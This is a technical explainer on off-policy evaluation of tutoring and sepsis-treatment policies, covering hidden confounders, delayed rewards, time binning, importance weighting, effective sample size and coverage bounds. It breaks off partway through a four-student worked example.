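# Off-policy evaluation of tutoring and treatment policies with hidden states and delayed outcomes

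## What off-policy evaluation is, and what student and patient records leave out

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records made while some other rule was choosing the actions. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may arrive late. Tutoring software and hospitals both produce such records in bulk, and learning a new rule from them can take little computation. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) learned new rules for assigning exercises from four large sets of tutoring logs within seconds. Testing a new rule takes far longer, because the usual way is to use it on people. OPE is meant to provide an answer, or at least a warning, from existing records first. A related task,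 off-policy selection, uses the same estimates to choose among several candidate rules.

### A probability tutor and a sepsis patient

*HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023) describes logs from a web-based tutor that teaches probability to undergraduates in a computer science course at a large public university in the United States. The logs cover 1,307 students over seven semesters. Each student read a textbook, sat a pre-test, worked through the same ten problems in the same order and then sat a post-test. For each problem, the tutor decided whether the student would solve it alone, study a worked solution, or work it out with the tutor. In the first six semesters it chose among these three options at random. The software logged 142 attributes of each student's work, such as the average time per step, the percentage of correct entries and the number of hints requested.

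None of the ten decisions received a score of its own. The only result was the normalised learning gain, which scales a student's improvement by the room there was to improve. With test marks between 0 and 1, Gao and colleagues computed it as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{post-test} - \text{pre-test}}{\sqrt{1 - \text{pre-test}}}$$

so a student who went from 0.36 to 0.68 had a gain of 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Other studies leave out the square root, which would turn the same improvement into 0.5. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on the same tutor, reports both versions, and gains from different papers are comparable only if the formula is the same. The tutor, named Pyrenees, has by now served more than 3,000 students over 11 academic years.

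The medical case is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most advanced stage, mortality can reach 50%. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, each with 47 features including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. Every four hours, a rule must set the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each has five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions. The outcome is whether the patient died within 90 days of admission, which may not be known until days after the last decision.

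### States, policies and value

The same terms apply to tutoring and treatment. The *state* is everything about a person at a given moment that bears on what happens next, and an *observation* is the part of the state that is recorded. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each observed situation. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and outcomes for one person. A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, and the *value* of a policy is the average total reward per person if that policy chose the actions. The *behaviour policy* is the rule, human or automatic, that produced the recorded actions, and the *target policy* is the new one to be evaluated.

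| | Probability tutor | Sepsis care |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the student understands, and how seriously they are working | The illness itself, with any other conditions nobody charted |
| Observation | 142 logged attributes | 47 features, summarised every four hours |
| Action | Solve, study, or work together | One of 25 dose combinations |
| Trajectory | Ten problems | Up to 20 four-hour steps |
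| Reward | Learning gain, after the post-test | Positive for survival, negative for death |
| Behaviour policy | A random pick among three | The doctors' decisions |

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At every step the person is in a state that nobody sees directly. The state produces an observation, such as a set of vital signs, and the policy picks an action based on the observations so far. The person then moves to a new state, and a reward follows. The probabilities of moving to each state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the person reached the current state. This is the Markov property, and observations often lack it. Two patients with the same blood pressure this hour may have received very different amounts of fluid since yesterday, so a good policy often needs the history as well as the latest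 reading.

A POMDP is a tuple $(S, A, O, P, \Omega, R, \gamma)$, where $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of states, actions and observations. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $\Omega(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. $R(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The evaluator has the observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ at each step $t$, but does not know $S$, $P$ or $\Omega$.

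A target policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ can use only the observable history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The behaviour policy $\beta$ may depend on more information. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020) write it as a function of the hidden state, $\beta(a \mid s_t)$. This fits a hospital reasonably well, because the doctor at the bedside knows things that are not in the database.

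The quantity that OPE has to estimate is the expected discounted sum of rewards over the $T$ steps of a trajectory, with the target policy choosing the actions:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \;\middle|\; a_t \sim \pi\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over people and over the randomness in how they respond and which actions the policy draws. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100 and set $\gamma$ to 0.95. Stays averaged 13 steps and 21% of patients died, so the doctors' policy had a value of roughly $0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21)$, or 30. With no deaths, it would have been about 51. An estimate well above 50 for a new policy therefore implies that everyone survives and stays are much shorter, or that the estimate is wrong. Discounting also makes a late death lower the value less than an early one, which a clinician might not want.

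If the target policy $\pi$ had produced the records, we could evaluate it by averaging their discounted outcomes. In OPE, the behavior policy $\beta$ produced the $N$ recorded trajectories, so we have to estimate the average outcome under $\pi$ from people who never received it.

### Why not simply try the new policy

With patients, the main reason to evaluate a policy on existing records before trying it is the risk of harm. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to their sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The records held almost no severely ill patients who had gone untreated, so the data gave no evidence that minimal treatment was worse, and the algorithm chose it over aggressive treatment, which was followed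 by many deaths. A trial of that policy would have withheld care from the people most likely to die.

The main obstacles to testing a policy live on students are the time it takes and the number of participants it needs. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that a live test takes several semesters in education and several years in healthcare, and that recruiting participants adds to the cost. Some trials also need approval first. For instance, developers of a new medical device controller may have to justify its safety before testing it on patients.

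Islam's dissertation shows how little data one semester provides for comparing policies. In spring 2026, 104 students finished the probability tutor under one of three policies, one random and two learned. Excluding students who already had full marks on the pre-test left groups of 16, 27 and 26, and Islam added 11 students from the previous offering of the course to the smallest group. The two learned policies produced average learning gains of 0.69 and 0.49 (by the formula without the square root). The difference is large, but with groups this small it could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.11). Comparing ten candidate policies this way would take a department years.

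Some platforms have enough students to test policies live. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports live tests in a large online tutoring system, which randomly assigned practice sessions to either a learned policy for giving help or a randomised one. Two test periods in 2023, of nine days and about five weeks, yielded over 166,000 sessions, and the learned policy did better in all six courses. The outcomes, such as whether a student's next attempt was correct, were known within the session. A university course with a post-test at the end has too few students and has to wait longer for results. An intensive care unit has the same limits, and testing policies on its patients also raises ethical problems.

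A model can fit past data accurately and still lead to bad decisions, a general point that Zhao (2026) makes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature. The model predicts what happens under the old policy. For example, sicker patients get heavier treatment and die more often, so a model can predict death quite accurately from heavy treatment, and a rule built on that model would stop treating people. Most work on student records, as Girard and colleagues point out, predicts the next answer or eventual mastery, and much less of it evaluates interventions that nobody tried.

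Accuracy in imitating past decisions has the same limit. The best method in Islam's retrospective tests predicted which of the three options students with high learning gains had chosen, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the learned policy resembles what successful students did, but it gives no evidence of whether they would have learned more from a different choice, because every departure from the record counts as an error, even one that would have helped.

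### Three gaps in the records

Computing $V^{\pi}$ directly would require people treated according to $\pi$, their full states, and a reward for every step. In student and patient records, a different rule chose the actions, part of the state is hidden, and the step-by-step rewards are missing.

Ten decisions with three options each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences. Suppose the old tutor gave the three options equal odds and the target policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same situation. A student's chance of having received exactly the sequence the target policy would have chosen is then 1 in 59,049. The logs cover 1,307 students, so almost certainly none of them received that full sequence. Estimators therefore have to use partial matches, for example by giving trajectories importance weights based on how much likelier their actions are under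 the target policy than under the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy's probabilities are known by design for the semesters in which the tutor chose at random. In the hospital, nobody recorded how likely a doctor was to give a certain dose, so the analyst must estimate that too.

Hidden state biases an evaluation when it influenced both the action and the outcome, a problem known as confounding. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tends to prescribe Drug A to wealthier patients, who can afford it. Wealthier patients also tend to do better whatever they take, so if the database doesn't record wealth, Drug A looks more effective than it is. The tutor's early logs avoid this error because actions were drawn at random and so could not depend on any understanding the logs didn't record. Logs from later semesters can have this error because students chose for themselves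 how to tackle each problem, and they know things about their own grasp of the material that the 142 attributes may miss.

The error can be serious. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recounts an experiment by Michael Oberst and David Sontag with a simulated sepsis ward, in which they hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status while learning a treatment policy. Two standard OPE methods gave optimistic estimates of the policy's value, but it did badly when the experimenters ran it on the simulated patients. The experiment is simplified, but testing the policy this way on real patients would have required a trial.

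The same doubt arises in real studies, where there is no simulator to settle it. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, examines a 2025 study called OVISS, which used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start the vasopressor vasopressin in septic shock. OVISS projected that following the learned policy would lower the odds of death by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.81). The model used 14 current measurements, and the data left out important influences on treatment and survival, such as the choice of early antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give only low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the trials mostly concern whether to give the drug rather than when.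 Murray and colleagues still find the projected benefit larger than they would expect, and urge caution.

Even the variables a database includes may be incomplete or ambiguous. Gao and colleagues (2023) used records from 221,700 hospital visits in which, on average, 78.6% of the values for the 15 sepsis-related measurements were missing. Zhao adds that an "action" in such records may be an order a doctor entered, whether or not anyone carried it out.

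A reward recorded only at the end can be *sparse* or *aggregated*. It is sparse if only reaching the goal counts, as when a mouse in a maze gets food at the end and the corridors on the way are worth almost nothing in themselves. An aggregated reward is a single score that sums up many steps, each of which made some difference that nobody measured. Gao and colleagues argued in 2023 that learning and recovery are of this second type. A student improves a little, or fails to, with each problem, and the post-test measures the total. If the reward is sparse, $r_t = 0$ for every step before the last. If it is aggregated, the observed gain equals $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, where the separate $r_t$ are unknown.

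Researchers use both readings for this type of tutor. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) set the reward to zero at every step but the last, as Gottesman and colleagues do for sepsis. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten problems, this sparse reading multiplies a student's gain by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, whereas under the aggregated reading the discounted sum is the gain itself. The aggregated reading also leaves the reward for each problem to be estimated, since a gain of 0.4 might have come in equal parts from all ten problems or entirely from the third. One student's log is not enough to determine the split, but a method such as HOPE can try to recover it by comparing many students.

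Evaluators can replace the missing rewards with something measurable, but this changes the question. Girard and colleagues reward the tutor with the difficulty of each exercise the student answers correctly, and with nothing for a wrong answer. This reward can be calculated from any log, but they note that it measures well-judged challenge and does not directly measure learning. Teaching that improves performance on the next exercise may do little for the post-test. In medicine, Gottesman and colleagues warn that holding blood pressure at a target may not correlate strongly with survival. For their hospital records, Gao and colleagues in 2023 deducted points each time a patient entered a worse stage of sepsis (5 for infection, 10 for inflammation, 20 for organ failure, 50 for septic shock) and gave points back on recovery. This provides rewards for many of the steps, using weights based on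 guidance from two experienced clinicians.

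## Preparing the log and checking that it covers the new policy

Hospital databases and tutoring servers store timestamped events, such as a blood test at 13:00, a new infusion rate at 13:14 or a request for a hint at 13:15. Before running any estimator, an evaluator has to divide these events into episodes, steps, observations, actions and outcomes, and each choice can change the estimate. The resulting log must contain enough people who received something like the new policy. Zhao argues that researchers should check this before they optimise a policy, instead of listing it as a limitation afterwards.

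### Episodes and time steps

An episode is the stretch of record that becomes one trajectory. It is easy to define for the probability tutor, because the ten problems fall between a pre-test and a post-test, but hospital stays have no such clear boundaries. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, took the first intensive-care stay of each hospital admission and kept the record from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it, so no trajectory could exceed 80 hours. The hours before onset therefore come only from patients who went on to develop sepsis, which clinicians could not have known at the time.

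*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) studied insulin infusions and started a new episode whenever a patient's record showed no activity for more than 24 hours, which turned 12,238 patients into 19,449 episodes. Averaging over these episodes gives a value per episode rather than per patient, so patients with several episodes count several times. Episodes from the same patient are probably similar, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

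Trajectory length can also cause problems. The hospital trajectories that Gao and colleagues used ranged from 1 to 1,160 steps, and an estimator that normalises the importance weights separately at each step gave no meaningful result on them, probably because their lengths varied so much. Sun and Tang removed stays too short to fill one eight-hour step so that they could compare the same patients at every step size. They warn that this may bias the sample, since patients with short stays may have recovered quickly or died quickly.

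The time step is the interval between decisions in the log. Eleven of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used four-hour steps, largely because an influential 2018 study did. Sun and Tang define the action for a step as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose during it, each sorted into five levels. The boundaries between fluid levels have to scale with the step. Half a litre of fluid is aggressive treatment over one hour but not over eight, so an analyst who changes the step and keeps the old boundaries changes how intensive a treatment each level represents.

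### Orders, doses and what came before them

Hospital records may list orders instead of delivered doses, so the analyst has to decide which to evaluate. A policy on a bedside screen would only issue recommendations, which staff could accept, change, delay or ignore. If the log's actions are delivered doses, the estimate is the policy's value when staff always follow it. If they are orders, the estimate includes the effect of the hospital's usual differences between orders and doses, provided staff would treat the new policy's orders like the old ones.

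The order of events within a step is a more common source of error. Suppose the log uses four-hour steps starting at noon, and a nurse measures high blood glucose at 13:00 and raises the insulin rate at 13:14. One convention pairs the action with observations from its own step, noon to 16:00. These include glucose readings taken after the insulin began to work, so the policy's input includes the effect of the decision it is supposed to make. This is look-ahead bias. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) studies such misalignment in sepsis treatment.

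The usual remedy, which Sun and Tang use, is to pair each action with observations from the previous step, here 8:00 to noon. But the insulin increase then appears to follow a morning of normal glucose, and the spike at 13:00 becomes the next observation, as if the insulin had caused it.

Frost and colleagues counted how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Massachusetts hospital. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a low one, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in over 70% of these pairs, and wider bins made the problem worse. A similar figure is expected if measurements fall evenly through the hour, because a response 14 minutes later then lands in the same one-hour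 bin 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin 94% of the time. Averaging within bins also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

Frost and colleagues tested how resampling a log affects an evaluation, using simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts their simulator in place of animal studies. A simulated clinician adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, producing a log of 10 million steps. The researchers made resampled copies of the log, one that treated every 10 minutes as a new decision and others with two-hour and four-hour bins. They trained three algorithms on each version and let the resulting policies treat new simulated patients at irregular intervals.

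Policies trained on the untouched log did best. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the untouched log. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a policy's value offline by repeatedly fitting a model of future reward to the recorded steps, predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the binned policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the untouched log and the ten-minute version. FQE was fitted to the same distorted record as the policies, so its estimates could not reveal the distortion.

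Resampling may do less damage to real data than it did in the simulation. The simulated patients had only four recorded variables, so losing any detail mattered more, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The damage is still a concern because resampling is common. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data, and 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

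Their alternative is to keep every decision at its real time and model the gaps between decisions, which makes the problem a semi-Markov decision process. If the next decision comes $\Delta t$ time units later, the evaluator adds up the rewards during the gap and discounts everything after it by $\gamma^{\Delta t}$ instead of $\gamma$. This method needs the original timestamps, which many prepared datasets no longer include.

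A tutor's log is easier to align because the software records its own decisions as it makes them, but the data for a decision can still include information from after it. An attribute such as the percentage of correct entries must cover only problems finished before the decision. If an analyst computes it once over the whole session, the log for problem three contains information from problem nine.

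### The outcome and its window

Sun and Tang scored 100 for a patient who was alive at discharge or at the end of the record, and 0 otherwise. By that measure, 5.9% of their 18,377 stays ended in death. Their longest trajectories end about two days after onset, whereas Gottesman and colleagues, in their 2018 sepsis analysis, counted deaths within 90 days and found 21% mortality. The two groups of patients differ, so the window doesn't explain the whole gap. But under a short window, a treatment that delays death by a week can look as good as one that prevents it.

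The effect of the discount factor depends on the length of the time step. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a patient who survives to the end of an 80-hour record contributes about 83 points in four-hour steps but about 45 in one-hour steps. Sun and Tang used 0.99 while learning their policies but set the factor to 1 for evaluation. The value is then the percentage of patients who survive, which readers can compare with the ward's actual survival rate.

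### Logged and estimated probabilities

Importance weights require the behaviour policy's probability for every recorded action. Tutoring software should store this probability each time it makes a decision, because the policy may change from term to term. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) uses records from a probability and statistics course at North Carolina State University in which a mixture of policies had taught the first 1,148 students over four years. Gao and colleagues proved that, with such a mixture, a weighted estimate still approaches the true value as records accumulate, provided every old policy gave at least some fixed minimum probability to each action the new policy might choose.

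To estimate the doctors' probabilities, Sun and Tang found the patient-steps most similar to each one and took the share that received each dose combination. They chose the settings by the area under the ROC curve, which was between 0.77 and 0.81 when every action counted equally. That score measures how well a model ranks the actions, but a weight depends on the probability itself. If doctors give a dose 2% of the time and the model estimates 4%, the weight is half what it should be, even if the ranking is perfect. Sun and Tang note that no accepted standard exists for judging these models. They also tried a neural network, but left it out of the evaluation because it produced low effective sample sizes. A model that averages over many patients tends to give less extreme weights whether or not it is accurate, so a high effective sample size isn't evidence that the probabilities are right.

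Small errors in the estimated probabilities multiply along a trajectory. If every estimate is 10% too low, the weight of a ten-step trajectory is 2.9 times too large, and that of an 80-step trajectory about 4,600 times. Normalising the weights cancels an error shared by everyone, but not if the errors differ between patients or the trajectories differ in length. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) formalises this with a bound on the estimation error that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

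Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the action probabilities from the same records used for the evaluation often gave a lower error than using the true ones. Suppose a tutor picks among three options with equal probability for 100 students, and by chance 40 of them study a worked solution instead of the expected 33. We want to evaluate the policy "always study". The true probability of 1/3 gives each of those 40 students a weight of 3, so the sum of their weighted gains, divided by 100, is 20% higher than their average gain. The observed share, 0.4, gives each a weight of 2.5, which corrects for the chance excess and makes the estimate equal their average gain.

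The correction is an advantage mainly in large samples. A theorem in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) splits the squared error into a variance term and a remainder. The variance term shrinks as the model of the old policy takes in more of the history. The remainder contains a constant raised to twice the number of steps, divided by $n^{3/2}$ for $n$ trajectories, so with few people and many steps it can outweigh the reduction in variance. If a tutor logged its probabilities, an evaluator can compute the estimate with both the logged and the estimated probabilities, and a large difference is a reason to investigate. In a hospital, only estimated probabilities are available, and no model of the record can recover a probability that depended on something unrecorded, which is the problem of confounding.

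### What a released dataset must keep

Many evaluators see only a public release of the log, with some variables removed or grouped for privacy or convenience. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when such a release still allows evaluation for a single decision. Their condition is that if two situations look identical in the release, each action must have the same importance weight under the target policy in both.

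An activity app might decide by coin toss whether to send each user a suggestion to walk. Half the users have been sitting still and half have been moving, but the released data omit this. A new policy would send the suggestion only to those sitting still. In the released data, half of the people who got the suggestion went for a walk, and so did half of those who didn't. This would happen if sitting users walked only when they got the suggestion and active users walked only when they didn't, in which case the new policy would always succeed. It would also happen if the reverse were true, in which case the new policy would always fail. Data from a million more users would not distinguish the two cases. The release has to include whether each user had been sitting still because the weight depends on it. When the suggestion is sent, the weight is 2 for a sitting user and 0 for an active one.

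Lee and colleagues tested a real case with HeartSteps, a mobile-health programme that suggests physical activity. A later version of the programme used a threshold of fewer than 150 steps in the preceding 40 minutes. The public data include step counts by the minute and a 40-minute total. The researchers removed the total, grouped the minutes into bins, and checked whether the binned record still showed which side of the threshold a person was on at each of 6,590 time points. Five-minute bins left about 6.6% of points undecided, and half-hour bins left 33% to 51%, depending on where the bins began. Restoring the 40-minute total settled all of them. A data release can therefore drop most of the fine detail if it keeps the quantities that the policies under evaluation use.

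The same result suggests how to repair a release that is too coarse. Lee and colleagues tested this on KuaiRec, a video recommendation dataset that records nearly every user's response to every video, by adding a label with up to 64 categories to each coarse record. When they built the categories from the target policies' own action probabilities, the interval of possible differences between two policies shrank by a median of 93%. It shrank by only 26% to 30% when the categories were based on general user features or assigned at random. The curator therefore needs some idea of which policies people will want to evaluate. Lee and colleagues do not cover sequences of decisions, where a release would have to preserve more.

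### Coverage and the effective sample size

Formally, coverage requires the behaviour policy to give a probability above zero to every action wherever the target policy does. A tutor that picks among three options at random meets this condition for every possible target policy, but that guarantees very little in practice. There are 59,049 possible sequences of actions, so among the tutor's 1,307 students, the expected number whose full sequence matches a deterministic target policy is 0.02. Even 1,307 is too high a count, because it includes the last semester, when Gao and colleagues tested their new policies.

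Policies that keep some randomness are easier to evaluate, and the effective sample size measures how much easier. Let $w_i$ be the importance weight of trajectory $i$ and $G_i$ its outcome. If the outcomes are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and we treat the weights as fixed, the weighted average has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\, \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

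A plain average of $m$ equally weighted outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be about as informative:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because the expected weight under the behaviour policy is always 1. At a single step it is $\sum_a \beta(a)\,\pi(a)/\beta(a)$, which is the sum of the target policy's probabilities.

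Only the second moment $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ remains, and for the tutor we can compute it by hand. At one step it is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\beta(a)$. Take a policy that gives its preferred option probability 0.5 and each of the others 0.25. With $\beta(a) = 1/3$ the second moment is

$$3 \times (0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2) = 1.125$$

This is the same in every situation, whichever option the policy prefers there, so over ten steps the moments multiply to $1.125^{10} \approx 3.25$. The effective sample size is 1,307 / 3.25, or about 400 students. The calculation needs no outcomes, so an evaluator can do it before looking at a single test score. Repeating it for other policies shows how quickly the information disappears:

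| Probability of the preferred option | Second moment per step | Over ten steps | Effective students out of 1,307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (same as the log) | 1 | 1 | 1,307 |
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 3.25 | 402 |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 16.1 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 1.605 | 113 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 1.98 | 926 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 59,049 | 0.02 |

A department would need records from more than 90,000 students to get an effective sample size of 100 for a policy that takes its preferred action 80% of the time.

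The effective sample size computed from an actual log can look better than this. Students with very large weights are rare, so a small log probably contains none of them, and the weights it does contain look fairly even. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1. If it is far below 1, the log lacks the students who matter most to the estimate.

Sun and Tang's sepsis results show the same decay with real patients. Shorter steps mean more decisions per stay, and more chances for the new policy to disagree with the doctors. Their test set was 15% of the 18,377 stays, or about 2,750. For policies learned and evaluated at the same step size, they obtained:

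| Time step | Effective sample size | Estimated survival, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) |

The doctors' figure was 94.1%, which lies inside all four intervals, so the evaluation doesn't show that any of these policies differs from ordinary care. The effective sample sizes also depend partly on cutoffs that Sun and Tang set by hand because they found no standard for choosing them.

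Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% where the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. One policy scored 96.9% on an effective sample of about two patients. When nearly everyone survives, an estimate based on two patients will usually be high, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to select one with almost no evidence behind it. Sun and Tang therefore chose the best policy among those above a minimum effective sample size. Zhao asks researchers to report the effective sample size routinely. In one evaluation on a stroke registry, it was 0.21% of the sample.

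Sun and Tang's numbers also depend on softening. Their learned policies recommend one dose combination in each situation, which would give most patients a weight of zero. They therefore evaluated a blend that follows the recommendation with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws from the doctors' estimated behaviour. The blend follows the recommendation at every step for only 12% of patients over 20 four-hour steps, and for about 0.02% over 80 one-hour steps. The estimates describe these blends, and the one-hour blend draws from ordinary care many more times than the four-hour one.

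### What to do when coverage fails

Coverage can fail, as with the tutor, because a long sequence of choices is rare even though each choice is common. More records, or a less ambitious question, will help. Coverage can also fail because doctors almost never made a particular treatment choice for some kind of patient. For example, doctors almost always treat severe septic shock, so another ten years of the same practice would add few records of untreated patients.

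The simplest response is to keep the new policy close to past practice. Sun and Tang trained their policies with a method that rules out any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy falls below a threshold. In the table for the tutor, lowering the probability of the preferred option from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the effective sample from about one student to 400. A policy this close to past practice can improve only modestly on what people already do, though it may be easier to introduce. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* lists two drawbacks of a learned policy that differs substantially from what clinicians do, low confidence in its evaluation and potential disruption to their work.

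Another response is to shorten the horizon. An evaluator can ask how students would do if the tutor followed the new policy for the first three problems and went back to random choice for the other seven. A fixed policy then matches 1 student in 27, which leaves about 48 students, or 145 if the tutor follows it for only two problems. This question is narrower, but it can be answered. Lengthening the time step also reduces the number of decisions, and it raised Sun and Tang's effective sample sizes. But Frost and colleagues' results are a strong argument against it, because wider bins make the weights look better while scrambling the order of events.

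When a policy chooses actions on which the records have too little data, its estimated value should be reported as an interval. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) develops one for ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records so that anyone could test treatment policies. It has 713 patient states and 25 actions. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records, so the simulator's outcomes for the rest are based on an assumption. By default, the simulator treats a rare action like the average of the common ones in that state. A harsher option in the software makes any rare action lead to death.

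The choice between these rules can decide the result. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78 under the averaging rule, about the same as the doctors, and 0.01 under the harsh one. The doctors' rate drops from 0.78 to 0.42, because almost half of simulated stays include at least one rare action.

Alif and colleagues treat the two rules as the ends of a range. Let $L$ be the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving a rare action, and $p$ the probability of receiving at least one. After the first rare action, the records are consistent with any survival probability from 0 to 1, so the true survival rate lies between $L$ and $L + p$. The harsh rule gives $L$. For the doctors, $L$ is 0.416 and $p$ is 0.476, so the upper end is 0.892. The range is wide, and calculating it requires no assumptions about the rare actions.

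The range becomes narrower if we assume that rare actions have no hidden benefit, meaning that on average they are no better than the common actions they stand in for. The averaging rule then gives the upper end of the range. This assumption is reasonable where doctors avoid a treatment because it does harm, but wrong where a good treatment is rare only because few doctors have adopted it. The assumption can't be checked from the records, so Alif and colleagues also calculate how much hidden benefit would overturn each conclusion.

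One policy counts as better than another here only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. For example, one version of a learning method may use only common actions and has a single value, 0.803. Another version of the same method may use any action, and its value lies between 0.705 and 0.802 if rare actions have no hidden benefit, or up to 0.838 if they do. The restricted version is better if we assume no hidden benefit, but rare actions would need to add only about 0.2 percentage points of survival to reverse that result.

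Most comparisons were at least this fragile. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rare actions, the records were enough to decide 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Half of the conclusions that needed the assumption no longer held once rare actions had 9% of their largest possible benefit. Without the assumption, no policy in a fixed set of 19 could be proven better than the doctors, or even than the random policy.

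Alif and colleagues also tested their method in simulations where they knew the correct answers. In a sepsis simulator with exact probabilities for the common actions, none of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. In small artificial worlds where they had given rare actions a hidden benefit, 2,342 of the 3,459 conclusions that assumed no such benefit were wrong, as expected. They recommend that benchmarks publish the range for every policy along with $p$, separate the conclusions that need the assumption from those that don't, and release the counts that show which actions are common.

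The range accounts only for uncertainty about rare actions. When the researchers estimated the common actions from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, as a real benchmark must, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong. Statistically guaranteed bounds on that extra error were too wide to settle any comparison. The share of settled comparisons that were wrong rose to 43.7% when the record left out patients' diabetes status.

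## Computing the estimate: reweighting, value models and combinations

An evaluator can estimate a target policy's value from a prepared log in two basic ways. The first is to reweight the recorded outcomes so that people who received what the target policy would have chosen count for more. The second is to fit a model of how people respond and use it to predict what the target policy would achieve. Several estimators combine the two.

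Researchers usually judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate $\hat V$ and the true value. It has two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \operatorname{Var}(\hat V) + \operatorname{Bias}(\hat V)^2$$

Variance measures how much the estimate would change with a different sample of people, and it shrinks as the log grows. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all such samples. If a model has the wrong form, more data won't remove the bias this causes. The error from reweighting is mostly variance, while the error from modelling is mostly bias.

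A log of four students shows how each method works. The tutor made two decisions per student, each time choosing action 1 (for example, showing a worked solution) or action 0 (letting the student solve the problem alone) with probability 0.5 each. The target policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8 at both steps.

| Student | Actions | Final score | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |
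| B | 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

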